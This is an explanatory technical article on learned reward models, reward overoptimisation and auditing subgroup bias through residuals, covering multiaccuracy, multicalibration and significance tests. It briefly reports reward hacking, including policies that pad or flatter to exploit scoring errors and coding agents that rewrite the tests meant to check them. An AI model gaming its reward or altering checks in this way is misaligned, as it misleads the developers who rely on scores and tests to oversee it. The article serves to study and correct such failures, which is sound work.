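# Finding and correcting subgroup bias in learned reward models by auditing their residuals

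## Reward models and how optimisation exploits their errors

A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs, trained to predict human or expert judgement. Companies that train language models use reward models because such judgement is slow and expensive. Annotators can compare thousands of answers, but training needs a score for every answer the model tries. So the company collects a limited set of judgements, fits a reward model to them, and uses it to score the rest. The policy is the model that produces the outputs and is trained to score highly; the reference model is the same model before that training. A developer can instead prompt an existing language model to score or compare outputs in place of human evaluators. Such an LLM judge is now a common training target, as Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues note in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), especially where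 the real measure is something like a physician's review of a clinical note.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate particular kinds of output, and a policy trained against it will then produce more of them. Residual auditing is a family of methods for finding and correcting these errors. The auditor trains a second model to predict the reward model's residuals (prediction minus label) and corrects the scores wherever those predictions succeed. The theory comes largely from research on fair prediction, and people have only recently begun to apply it to reward models.

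### From comparisons to a score

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut to it, a language model produces two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

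P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by one point, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point difference raises that to 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The network is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

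The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore changes none of the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the best policy either. Overrating every answer to a chemistry question by three points, for example, does no harm in this kind of training. Overrating matters when it favours some answers to a prompt over others.

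### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then adjusts the policy π to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes them than the reference model did. The penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A larger β means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of the β here.)

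This problem has an exact solution, the exponential tilt:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The tilt is optimal because substituting it into the objective gives (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_β.

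Actual training only approximates the tilt. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers use reinforcement-learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which are not guaranteed to reach it. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the tilt a simplifying assumption, but it is useful because it shows exactly how an error in the score changes the odds between answers. Under the tilt, the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(β × the gap in their scores). If the reward model overrates one answer by δ, its odds against the other are exp(βδ) times too high.

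In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a sound answer 50% of the time, a poor one 45% of the time, and a passable but showy one 5% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.7. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the showy answer 1.2, which is 0.5 too high.

| β | Sound | Poor | Showy | Showy, if scored correctly | Mean score | Mean true reward |
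|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 78.3% | 0.5% | 21.3% | 2.2% | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 57.5% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 0.5% | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 15.5% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.02% | 1.17 | 0.75 |

This reward model looks good on the reference model's own outputs, with an average error of 0.025 and 91% of pairs of different answers ranked correctly. Light optimisation helps a great deal because it mostly removes the poor answer. Further optimisation can then only shift probability between the sound answer and the showy one, and the reward model wrongly scores the showy one higher. The mean score keeps rising, but true reward peaks at a β between 4 and 5 and then declines. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the score correlates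 positively with true acceptability under the reference model but strong optimisation still moves probability onto the wrong output.

The derivative of mean true reward with respect to β is the covariance between true reward and score under the current policy. Mean true reward therefore rises with β as long as the two are positively correlated among the outputs the policy currently produces. A positive correlation among the initial policy's outputs doesn't guarantee that this will remain true as β increases.

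### Overoptimisation, measured

This rise and fall is called reward overoptimisation. The classic measurement of it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

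With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. It followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b were fitted to each setting. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose its formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early and did not improve the score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on training settings.

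Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. Pure noise would not be enough to cause a fall if it were independent of the true reward and both were normally distributed. Some of the selection would then favour noise, but the expected true reward would still rise with the proxy score. Errors of the kind Gao and colleagues describe are tied to particular kinds of output, so a second model used for auditing could learn to find them.

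One acknowledged limit of the experiment is that the gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment cannot reveal any mismatch between labels and what people really want. The models are also several generations old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4.

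Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To test how much more data helps, they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could support. This peak grew roughly as √log M, both under best-of-n and under an exponential tilt computed on 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. Growth in proportion to log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, but both rates are slow. A five-hundredfold increase in data raises √log M by about 40%. They also proved an upper bound proportional to √log M in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. The proof assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it leaves open whether labels aimed at the reward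 model's weak spots would raise the peak further.

### How the problem stands now

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and uses "reward hacking" broadly, for everything from padded or flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them. Correcting a reward score can help with padding and flattery but does very little about rewritten tests. Replacing human labels with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem, because the policy then learns to exploit the judge's errors. Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve it either. The divergence is one number for the whole distribution and carries no information about the direction of a change, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone while barely increasing the divergence. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each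 round, and averaging several reward models reduces it. The survey also describes a shift in detection from checks for one known artefact at a time, which Wang, Tian and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole, towards methods meant to catch flaws that nobody has listed.

The survey goes too far in treating the eventual decline as inevitable for any flawed score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample: a score that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n selection cannot lower true reward, however large n is. The same work cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which of these happens depends on how the errors line up with the outputs that optimisation favours. Nobody has a general account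 of when optimising a flawed score remains safe, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, lists this among the field's most important open problems.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way as the labels. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimised against the reward model. They built ten reward models by flipping different fractions of the training labels, used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, and optimised a policy against each model. The correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful predictor, but reward models of similar accuracy still produced policies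 of quite different quality.

One possible cause is the choice of test data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. But when Wen and colleagues drew test answers from the model they were optimising, the correlation did not consistently improve, so better sampling alone may not make a single average a reliable measure.

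A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a type of failure that it barely distinguishes from success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. Before training, the chance that a random success outscored a random failure was 0.850. For one type of failure, opening the wrong drawer, it was only 0.539, close to a coin toss. These runs made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Training against the reward model then raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Overall accuracy and the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues explain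 the result with the exponential tilt. Most early failures scored lower than both successes and wrong-drawer runs, so both became more common as those failures became rarer, as the sound and the showy answer do in the first rows of the table above.

Luo and colleagues could catch this because they had defined the wrong-drawer failure in advance and had a simulator to label every run. The developer of a chat model or a clinical note-writer has no predefined list of failures, only a sample of labelled outputs and an average. The developer therefore needs a way to find the kinds of output that a reward model overrates without knowing beforehand what they are.

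## Measuring bias on a subgroup

Before searching for kinds of output that the reward model overrates, a developer needs a way to measure how much it overrates a given kind. Each kind is called a subgroup, which is a set of inputs defined by some function of their features, such as "answers over 500 words" or "answers that contain code". Subgroups may overlap. Most of the definitions below come from research on fair prediction, where the inputs are people and a score might be the estimated chance that someone repays a loan. The algebra is the same when the inputs are a language model's outputs.

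### The residual

From here on, x stands for everything the reward model sees (prompt and answer together), f(x) for its prediction and y for the label. Some labels are absolute, such as a physician's verdict that a clinical note is acceptable (1) or not (0). The residual is then

f(x) − y

and a positive residual means that the reward model overrated the output. A single residual is mostly noise. If a note has a 70% chance of passing review and the reward model predicts 0.7, the residual is −0.3 when the note passes and +0.7 when it fails. Over many such notes the residuals average zero. Bias on a subgroup is an average that stays away from zero however many labels the developer collects.

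For comparisons, the prediction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the first answer, and the label is 1 if the person chose it and 0 otherwise:

P(first answer preferred) − (1 if the person chose the first answer, 0 if not)

Suppose the reward model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being chosen, on average, but people choose it 65% of the time. If the longer answer comes first in every pair, the average residual is +0.15.

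The order matters because swapping the two answers flips the sign of the residual. A subgroup such as "both answers discuss chemistry" includes a pair in either order, so when the answers are randomly ordered, its residuals average zero no matter how bad the reward model is. A useful subgroup of pairs has to contrast the two answers, such as "the first answer is longer" or "only the first answer cites a source". *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this approach to LLM judges, measuring the gap between the judge's confidence and the human preference rate within groups of compared pairs.

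Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so an audit based on comparisons cannot detect that a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount. That error does no harm in training, but it matters to a developer who uses a fixed score threshold to decide which outputs to publish.

A worse blind spot appears when both answers in every labelled pair share a feature. For example, if the reference model ends nearly every answer with an offer of further help, annotators almost never compare an answer that has the offer with one that lacks it. The residuals then carry almost no information about how the reward model scores that difference. A policy that learns to drop the offer, or to repeat it three times, is exploiting differences in reward that nobody has measured.

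The probability scale also compresses errors in pairs where one answer is much better than the other. If two answers are equally good, overrating the first by one point raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%. If the first answer is already four points better, the same error raises its chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The exponential tilt distorts the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the residual in the second is about a twentieth of the size. An audit of comparisons is therefore most sensitive to reward errors when the two answers are similar in quality.

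### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, start from the simplest condition. A predictor is accurate in expectation on a subgroup S if its average residual there is at most a small tolerance α in either direction:

|E[f(x) − y], averaged over x in S| ≤ α

(They compare f(x) with the true probability of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. On a large subgroup, the average probability and the average outcome agree up to sampling error.) This condition is weak because a predictor can meet it while getting every individual prediction wrong. For example, if every member of a subgroup has a 50% chance of success, a predictor that gives half of them 1 and the other half 0 meets the condition.

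Calibration rules this out. A predictor is calibrated on S if, for every value v, the labels average v among the members of S with predicted value v. The approximate version allows an error of α at each value and ignores up to a fraction α of the subgroup, because there is too little data to check a value that only a few outputs receive. In practice, auditors sort the scores into bins and check each bin.

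A predictor can be calibrated on S and still be biased on parts of S. If half the members always succeed and the other half always fail, predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on S, even if a simple feature separates the two halves. The remedy is to require calibration on many subgroups at once. The subgroup class C is the set of all subgroups that the developer wants the audit to cover.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a predictor multiaccurate if

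E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C

The expectation is over the audit distribution, from which the developer draws the labelled examples. Each c is a weighting function with values between −1 and 1. For an ordinary subgroup, c is 1 inside the subgroup and 0 outside it, but c can also be graded, for instance rising smoothly with the length of the answer. If C also contains the negative of each function, the bound covers underrating as well as overrating. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) applies the idea to models that score how well a generated image matches a prompt, with a separate condition for each prompt.

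This expectation is over all outputs, not just the members of the subgroup, so the condition is looser for rare subgroups. A subgroup that makes up a fraction γ of the outputs can pass with an average residual of α/γ. With α = 0.01, that allows a bias of 0.02 on half of the outputs, 0.2 on a twentieth, and a bias of any size on a hundredth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the average within each subgroup instead, but their algorithms require every subgroup in C to have some minimum size.

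Multicalibration is the stronger condition that the predictor is calibrated on every subgroup in C simultaneously. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a formulation from Gopalan and colleagues that expresses all of these conditions in one line:

|E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C and every w in W

W is a set of functions of the score. If w is always 1, the formula reduces to multiaccuracy. If each w picks out one band of scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9, the formula is the binned form of multicalibration. If c is always 1, the formula covers only calibration over the whole population.

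C cannot include every possible weighting function. Kim and colleagues point out that multiaccuracy on all of them would mean predicting every label exactly, which is impossible with a small sample. Researchers therefore limit C to subgroups that a simple computation can identify, such as combinations of four features or the leaves of a small decision tree. A reward model that passes the audit may still be badly biased on a subgroup outside C.

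### A bias that cancels across simple groups

Suppose a reward model scores four kinds of answer, each a quarter of the audit distribution, with these average residuals:

| | Code | Prose | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Short | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If C contains only long answers, short answers, code and prose, the reward model is perfectly multiaccurate, yet it is off by 0.2 on every intersection. Adding "long code" to C exposes the error, because the expectation for that group is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the reward model fails at any tolerance below 0.05. A weighting function equal to +1 on long code and short prose and −1 on the other two cells raises the expectation to the full 0.2.

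None of the four simple groups correlates with the residual, so no weighted sum of them can detect this bias, and a linear auditor given only length and content type will miss it. A two-level decision tree can represent the intersections, but finding the right one among hundreds of features is harder.

The policy chooses how long an answer to write, so it can exploit the error even though the prompt determines whether the answer is code or prose. On a coding prompt, the reward model favours the long answer over the short one by 0.4 more than it should. Under the exponential tilt with β = 5, this makes the odds of the long answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times too high. On prose prompts, the error favours short answers by the same amount. The policy would pad its code and cut its prose short, and an audit of length alone would have found no bias. Auditing comparisons doesn't by itself reveal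 the bias either, because the errors on code and prose cancel again over all pairs with the longer answer first. The bias shows up only in a narrower subgroup, such as pairs with the longer answer first on a coding prompt.

### A bias that cancels across score levels

Errors can also cancel between high and low scores. Suppose half of the long answers score 0.8 and have labels that average 0.6, while the other half score 0.3 and have labels that average 0.5. The reward model overrates the first half and underrates the second half by 0.2 each. The residual averages zero over all long answers, so the reward model is multiaccurate on them. It is not multicalibrated, because the long answers that score 0.8 have labels that average only 0.6.

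When a policy is optimized for high scores, the errors no longer cancel. If these are candidate answers to one prompt, the tilt with β = 5 multiplies the odds of a high scorer against a low scorer by exp(2.5), or about 12. High scorers then make up 92% of the long answers, and the average residual on long answers rises from 0 to +0.17. The reward model is unchanged, but the policy now favours answers whose scores are too high. These can displace better answers. For example, the tilt favours a long answer that scores 0.8 but is worth 0.6 over a short answer correctly scored at 0.75.

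The underrating at the bottom of the scale affects the policy much less, because the policy mostly avoids low-scoring answers whether they score 0.3 or 0.5. An average that weights both ends equally therefore predicts the effect of optimisation poorly, which is the main reason to want multicalibration for a reward model. In comparisons, the predicted preference probability takes the place of the score. For example, people might choose the longer answer in only 70% of the pairs where the reward model gives it a 90% chance of being preferred, and in 50% of the pairs where the predicted chance is 30%.

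### Putting a number on the error

The usual measure of miscalibration sorts a subgroup's outputs into bins by score, takes the absolute value of the average residual in each bin, and averages these values with weights in proportion to the size of the bins:

binned calibration error = Σ over bins of (share of the subgroup in the bin) × |average residual in the bin|

It equals 0.2 for the long answers just described, although their average residual is zero. The worst-group binned calibration error is the largest value over all subgroups in C.

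In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied a binned measure of calibration to reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each model scores four candidate answers to a prompt. They converted the scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer wrong. They measured calibration on the benchmark as a whole without searching for subgroups, and they leave open how miscalibration affects the language models trained on such scores.

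Binned error overstates miscalibration on small subgroups. Taking absolute values stops random errors in different bins from cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor has a positive expected error. With 50 outputs spread evenly over ten bins, that error is about 0.15. With 5,000 outputs, it is about 0.014. In a large family of subgroups, the subgroup with the largest binned error will therefore often be a tiny one with unlucky labels. Wider bins reduce the noise, but they also let real errors inside a bin cancel.

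*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration error without bins. It sorts a subgroup's outputs from the lowest score to the highest, keeps a running total of their residuals, and divides that total by the size of the subgroup. The error D is the gap between the highest and lowest points that the scaled total reaches, including its starting point of zero. (The paper's residuals have the opposite sign, which leaves D unchanged.) Equivalently, D is the largest absolute total residual over any unbroken range of scores, divided by the size of the subgroup. For the long answers above, the scaled total falls to −0.1 by the halfway point and climbs back to zero, so D is 0.1. Multiaccuracy misses this error because it checks only the endpoint, which is the average residual.

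They then scale D by sampling noise. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated on subgroup k, which has n outputs of equal weight, the endpoint of the running total has standard deviation

σ_k = √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x))) / n

and D is about 1.6 times σ_k on average, or a little less. The overall measure is

M = the largest value of D_k × σ₀/σ_k over all subgroups k

where σ₀ is the noise for the whole population, which itself counts as one of the subgroups. A subgroup with a hundredth of the data has roughly ten times the noise, so its D must be ten times as large to count equally.

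To see whether the scaling matters, Guy and colleagues predicted which Californian households own a tablet computer, using census data and up to 1,000 randomly generated subgroups with as few as ten members. They recalibrated the predictor with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing map from old scores to new ones. D for the whole population fell from 0.057 to 0.004, no more than sampling noise alone would produce. M fell from 0.057 to 0.017, so some subgroup was still clearly miscalibrated. Without the scaling, sampling noise in small subgroups makes recalibration look harmful, with the worst subgroup's D rising from 0.41 to 0.53. A perfectly calibrated predictor would have shown about 0.2 on the same small subgroups, and picking the worst of 1,000 inflates the figure further. Guy and colleagues call the unscaled maximum "completely useless". M does not correct for the number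 of subgroups, so a developer still has to work out how large it would be by chance.

The scaling is a problem for anyone who plans to optimise against the scores. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the data and its scores are similar to everyone else's, its D is multiplied by about 0.22, so an overrating of 0.5 counts as 0.11. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that M suppresses large errors on small subgroups while calibration is still poor overall, and they recommend it mainly for predictors that are already close to calibrated. Ranking subgroups by M suits someone who wants to fix the biggest problems in today's data first, but optimising a policy can make a rare kind of output common. In the earlier example, the showy answer made up 5% of outputs before optimisation and 85% at the strongest setting. A developer should therefore look at each subgroup's own D alongside its noise level, as well as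 M.

### Errors in the labels

Every measure so far treats the label as the truth. If t(x) is the quality that the developer really cares about, the residual splits into two parts:

f(x) − y = [f(x) − t(x)] − [y − t(x)]

The first bracket is the reward model's error and the second is the labeller's, so the residual is zero when the two are equal. Suppose annotators give confident-sounding answers 0.15 more than they deserve, and the reward model has learned to do the same. An audit with fresh labels from the same annotators will find no bias. A reward model that had avoided the mistake would show a residual of −0.15 on confident answers, and a correction based on the audit would introduce the annotators' bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in fair prediction, where multicalibration guards against bias that arises in learning from the data but not against unfairness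 in the data itself.

Random labeling errors also bias residuals when labels are binary. If annotators flip 10% of their verdicts regardless of content, outputs that deserve a pass 90% of the time will receive one only 82% of the time. A perfect reward model then has a residual of +0.08 on these outputs, and of −0.08 on outputs that deserve a pass 10% of the time. The long-answer example showed the same pattern of overrating at the top and underrating at the bottom. A reward model can therefore look miscalibrated on a subgroup that annotators find confusing, even when only the labels are wrong.

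Futami and Ishida show that an auditor can remove some label problems exactly if the auditor knows how the imperfect labels arose. In one of their settings, a developer has notes that physicians approved and a pile of unreviewed notes, but no record of rejections. Since y is either 0 or 1, the residual on a subgroup depends on the labels only through how many outputs are both acceptable and in the subgroup. The weighted average residual becomes

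E[c(x) · f(x)] over all notes − π × E[c(x)] over acceptable notes

where π is the share of all notes that are acceptable. (An extra factor w(f(x)) in both terms gives the version for multicalibration.) Say that 40% of the unreviewed notes are long, with an average score of 0.85, so the first term is 0.34. If half of the approved notes are long and π is 0.6, the second term is 0.30. The difference of 0.04, spread over the 40% of notes that are long, is an average overrating of 0.10.

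The answer depends heavily on π. If the true share were 0.7, the second term would be 0.35 and long notes would be slightly underrated. The method also assumes that the approved notes are a random sample of all acceptable ones, which fails if physicians review short notes first. Futami and Ishida derive similar formulas for two unlabelled pools with different known shares of acceptable outputs, and for acceptable outputs that each come with a confidence value. The two-pool estimate gets noisier as the shares approach each other, because the formula divides by a quantity that shrinks as they do.

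They tested the formulas on four tabular datasets, including census incomes and credit defaults, with six kinds of predictor. They started with clean labels, created imperfect ones by a known process, and checked the results against the clean-label values. Estimates from approved and unlabelled examples, and from two unlabelled pools, were mostly close to those values. Estimates from confidence values were further off, probably because the confidences came from another model and carried over its errors. The methods cover only binary labels, and the experiments did not include reward models.

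Their appendix gives a formula for recovering absolute residuals from comparisons. The formula assumes that the two items in a pair are random draws from the whole population, except that the preferred item is never the worse one. Preference data usually pair two answers to the same prompt, so the formula cannot be used as it stands to get around the unknown shift for each prompt.

These corrections don't work for a bias that the annotators share, because they require the auditor to know the process that links the observed labels to the true ones, and the auditor doesn't know that process when the bias is shared. To find such a bias, the auditor needs at least some labels from a source free of it, such as specialist reviewers with more time or a record of actual outcomes.

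## Finding biased subgroups by predicting the residual

The measures above all need a subgroup, and an auditor proposes one. An auditor is a learning algorithm that takes labelled outputs and returns a function meant to predict the residual. If that function also predicts the residual on outputs it was not fitted on, the reward model's errors follow a pattern. The outputs with the highest predictions then show what the reward model overrates.

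### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 2,000 outputs from the audit distribution, each with a fresh pass-or-fail label y. The developer subtracts each label from the reward model's score f(x) to get the residual. Next the developer picks a representation, the information the auditor receives about each output. It could be a few named features, such as length, or an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The developer uses half of the outputs to fit a simple regression that predicts the residual from the representation. This gives a function h, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The developer then averages h(x) · (f(x) − y) over the other half. The average is clearly positive if h tends to be high where the reward model overrates outputs and low where it underrates them.

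Kim and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let A be the auditor and D a sample of labelled outputs. The reward model passes (A, α)-multiaccuracy auditing if the function h that A fits to the residuals in D satisfies

E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] ≤ α

The average on the second half of the data estimates this expectation.

In the earlier example of long and short code and prose, the reward model was off by 0.2 in each of four cells, and the errors cancelled. If h is +1 on the overrated cells and −1 on the others, the average of h times the error on 1,000 test outputs is about 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.016, so the reward model fails at α = 0.05. But if h is the regression's own prediction, ±0.2 on the same cells, the average is only 0.04 and the reward model passes. The definition limits the range of h but doesn't fix its scale, so the developer has to fix the scale before choosing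 α.

The developer needs a separate test half because a flexible auditor finds patterns in noise. Suppose an unbiased reward model correctly gives every output a 50% chance of passing, and a tree sorts 1,000 outputs into 32 groups at random. Each group has about 31 outputs, so its average residual will typically be about 0.07 away from zero by chance. If h is the sign of each group's average, the audit result is about 0.07 on the data used for fitting and about zero on fresh data. Real trees choose groups by their residuals, which inflates the result on the fitting data further.

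Whether a reward model passes depends on the auditor, because the definition tests only the function that A returned, and the subgroup class may contain a better one. An auditor that always returns zero passes every reward model, and a linear auditor given only length and content type passes the one in the four-cell example. A pass therefore supports a claim about the whole class C only if the auditor reliably finds a function nearly as good as the best one in C. A failure needs no such guarantee, because if h predicts the residual on fresh data, the bias is real however the developer found h. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits recalibrated LLM judges, also describes its certificate as one-sided and warns against presenting a judge as approved because the test didn't reject it.

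### What different auditors can find

The simplest auditor goes through a fixed list of groups and returns the one with the largest weighted average residual. The result is easy to interpret because the group already has a name, such as "answers that cite a source", which might be overrated by 0.08. The auditor can find a biased intersection of groups only if someone included that intersection in the list.

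Ridge regression on an embedding needs no list. It fits h as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, with a penalty on large weights that keeps the fit stable when there are hundreds of coordinates and only a few thousand labels. The weights define a direction in the embedding along which outputs become steadily more overrated, so the method suits graded biases, such as a growing preference for confident language. It can find an intersection like "long code" only if some combination of coordinates already tracks it. To work out what the direction represents, the developer has to read the outputs with the largest values of |h|, and some with values near zero for contrast. When Kim and colleagues did this in a face-classification experiment, the top three images were all of women in the first round of auditing and all of dark-skinned women in the second.

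A shallow regression tree expresses intersections directly. For a model that predicts incomes, Kim and colleagues used trees of depth five, which can combine up to five conditions and split the data into at most 32 groups. Each group is defined by a rule, which for a reward model might be "contains code, over 400 words, score above 0.8". Readers can't interpret a rule if it uses features they don't understand, such as the 212th coordinate of an embedding. Standard trees also choose one split at a time, so they can miss the four-cell pattern, where splitting on length or content type helps only after the tree has split on the other.

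The choice of learning algorithm matters less if the representation has already lost the relevant information. A reward model's own last layer is an obvious representation to use, but training may have removed information the model does not use. Kim and colleagues compared a face classifier's last two layers with an embedding trained without labels, and the embedding mostly gave better corrections. The evidence is thin, though, because on dark-skinned women in one test set, the best and worst representations differed by about four errors in 88 images.

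In *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, the auditor receives a compressed version of the difference between two answers' embeddings, along with the LLM judge's confidence, which lets it find a bias confined to one part of the scale. This representation can hide some bias, so the paper bounds how much can remain on a group defined by the full text. One term in the bound is the product of two gaps: how much of the judge's error the representation misses, and how much of the group membership it misses. The product is small if either gap is small, so an audit can protect a group it could not have identified if the representation captures most of the judge's error.

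If both gaps are large, more data doesn't help. The earlier predictor gives everyone 0.5 when half always succeed and half always fail. If nothing in the representation separates the halves, no function of the representation correlates with the residual, and the predictor passes the audit although it is off by 0.5 every time. A developer who already suspects a group can close the gap by adding a yes-or-no feature for membership in it. In experiments on five preference datasets, adding such features for answer order, relative length and model family reduced the length bias left after correction by about 32% on average.

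### Telling a finding from noise

A positive average on the test half may still be luck, especially if the developer tried several auditors and kept the best. *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) develops a significance test for this situation, designed for models that predict medical risks and other yes-or-no outcomes. The null hypothesis is that the prediction is within a tolerance δ of the true probability in every subgroup.

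The version for overrating starts by splitting the labelled data. On the first part, the developer fits several residual models, for example random forests and kernel logistic regressions with different settings. On the second part, the developer sorts the outputs from the highest predicted residual to the lowest and goes down the list, adding up observed residuals weighted by predicted ones. The test statistic is the highest point that this running total reaches for any of the residual models:

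T = max over g and γ of (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − δ − yᵢ), summed over outputs with g(xᵢ) > γ

Here g is a residual model, γ is the cut-off where the sum stops, and n is the number of test outputs. If f(x) − δ is negative, zero replaces it. Statisticians call such a running total a CUSUM and use it to find where a process changes. "Adaptive" refers to the ordering, which comes from the data.

Sorting outputs by predicted residual helps because it gathers a small subgroup at the top of the list. If the reward model overrates 50 of 1,000 test outputs by 0.3 and is right about the rest, the average residual over all of them is 0.015. That is about one standard error from zero, too little to distinguish from noise. The average over the 50 alone is 0.3, more than four standard errors from zero. A real residual model won't isolate them perfectly, but if it places them all among the first 100, the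 average there is 0.15, or three standard errors from zero. Earlier tests either averaged over the whole population, which dilutes a small subgroup, or divided outputs into bins, which can split the subgroup.

Taking the maximum over many models and cut-offs raises T even when there is no bias, so the test needs a threshold that accounts for this. The developer simulates new labels for the test outputs, each a pass with probability f(x) − δ, which is the most overrating that the null hypothesis allows. The developer then recomputes T on many simulated sets, using the same residual models and cut-offs, to see how large it gets by chance. If the real T exceeds 95% of the simulated values, the developer rejects the null hypothesis. Feng and colleagues prove that this test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time at any sample size, without assumptions about the residual models. They also show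 that extra residual models reduce power only slightly, because their bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

A single split wastes data, so the test also has a cross-validated version, in which each fold takes a turn as the test set. The guarantee then holds only approximately, for large samples, but in simulations the false-alarm rate stayed at or below its target with as few as 100 examples. In preference data, comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, so they should all go into the same fold, as in the CaLLM experiments.

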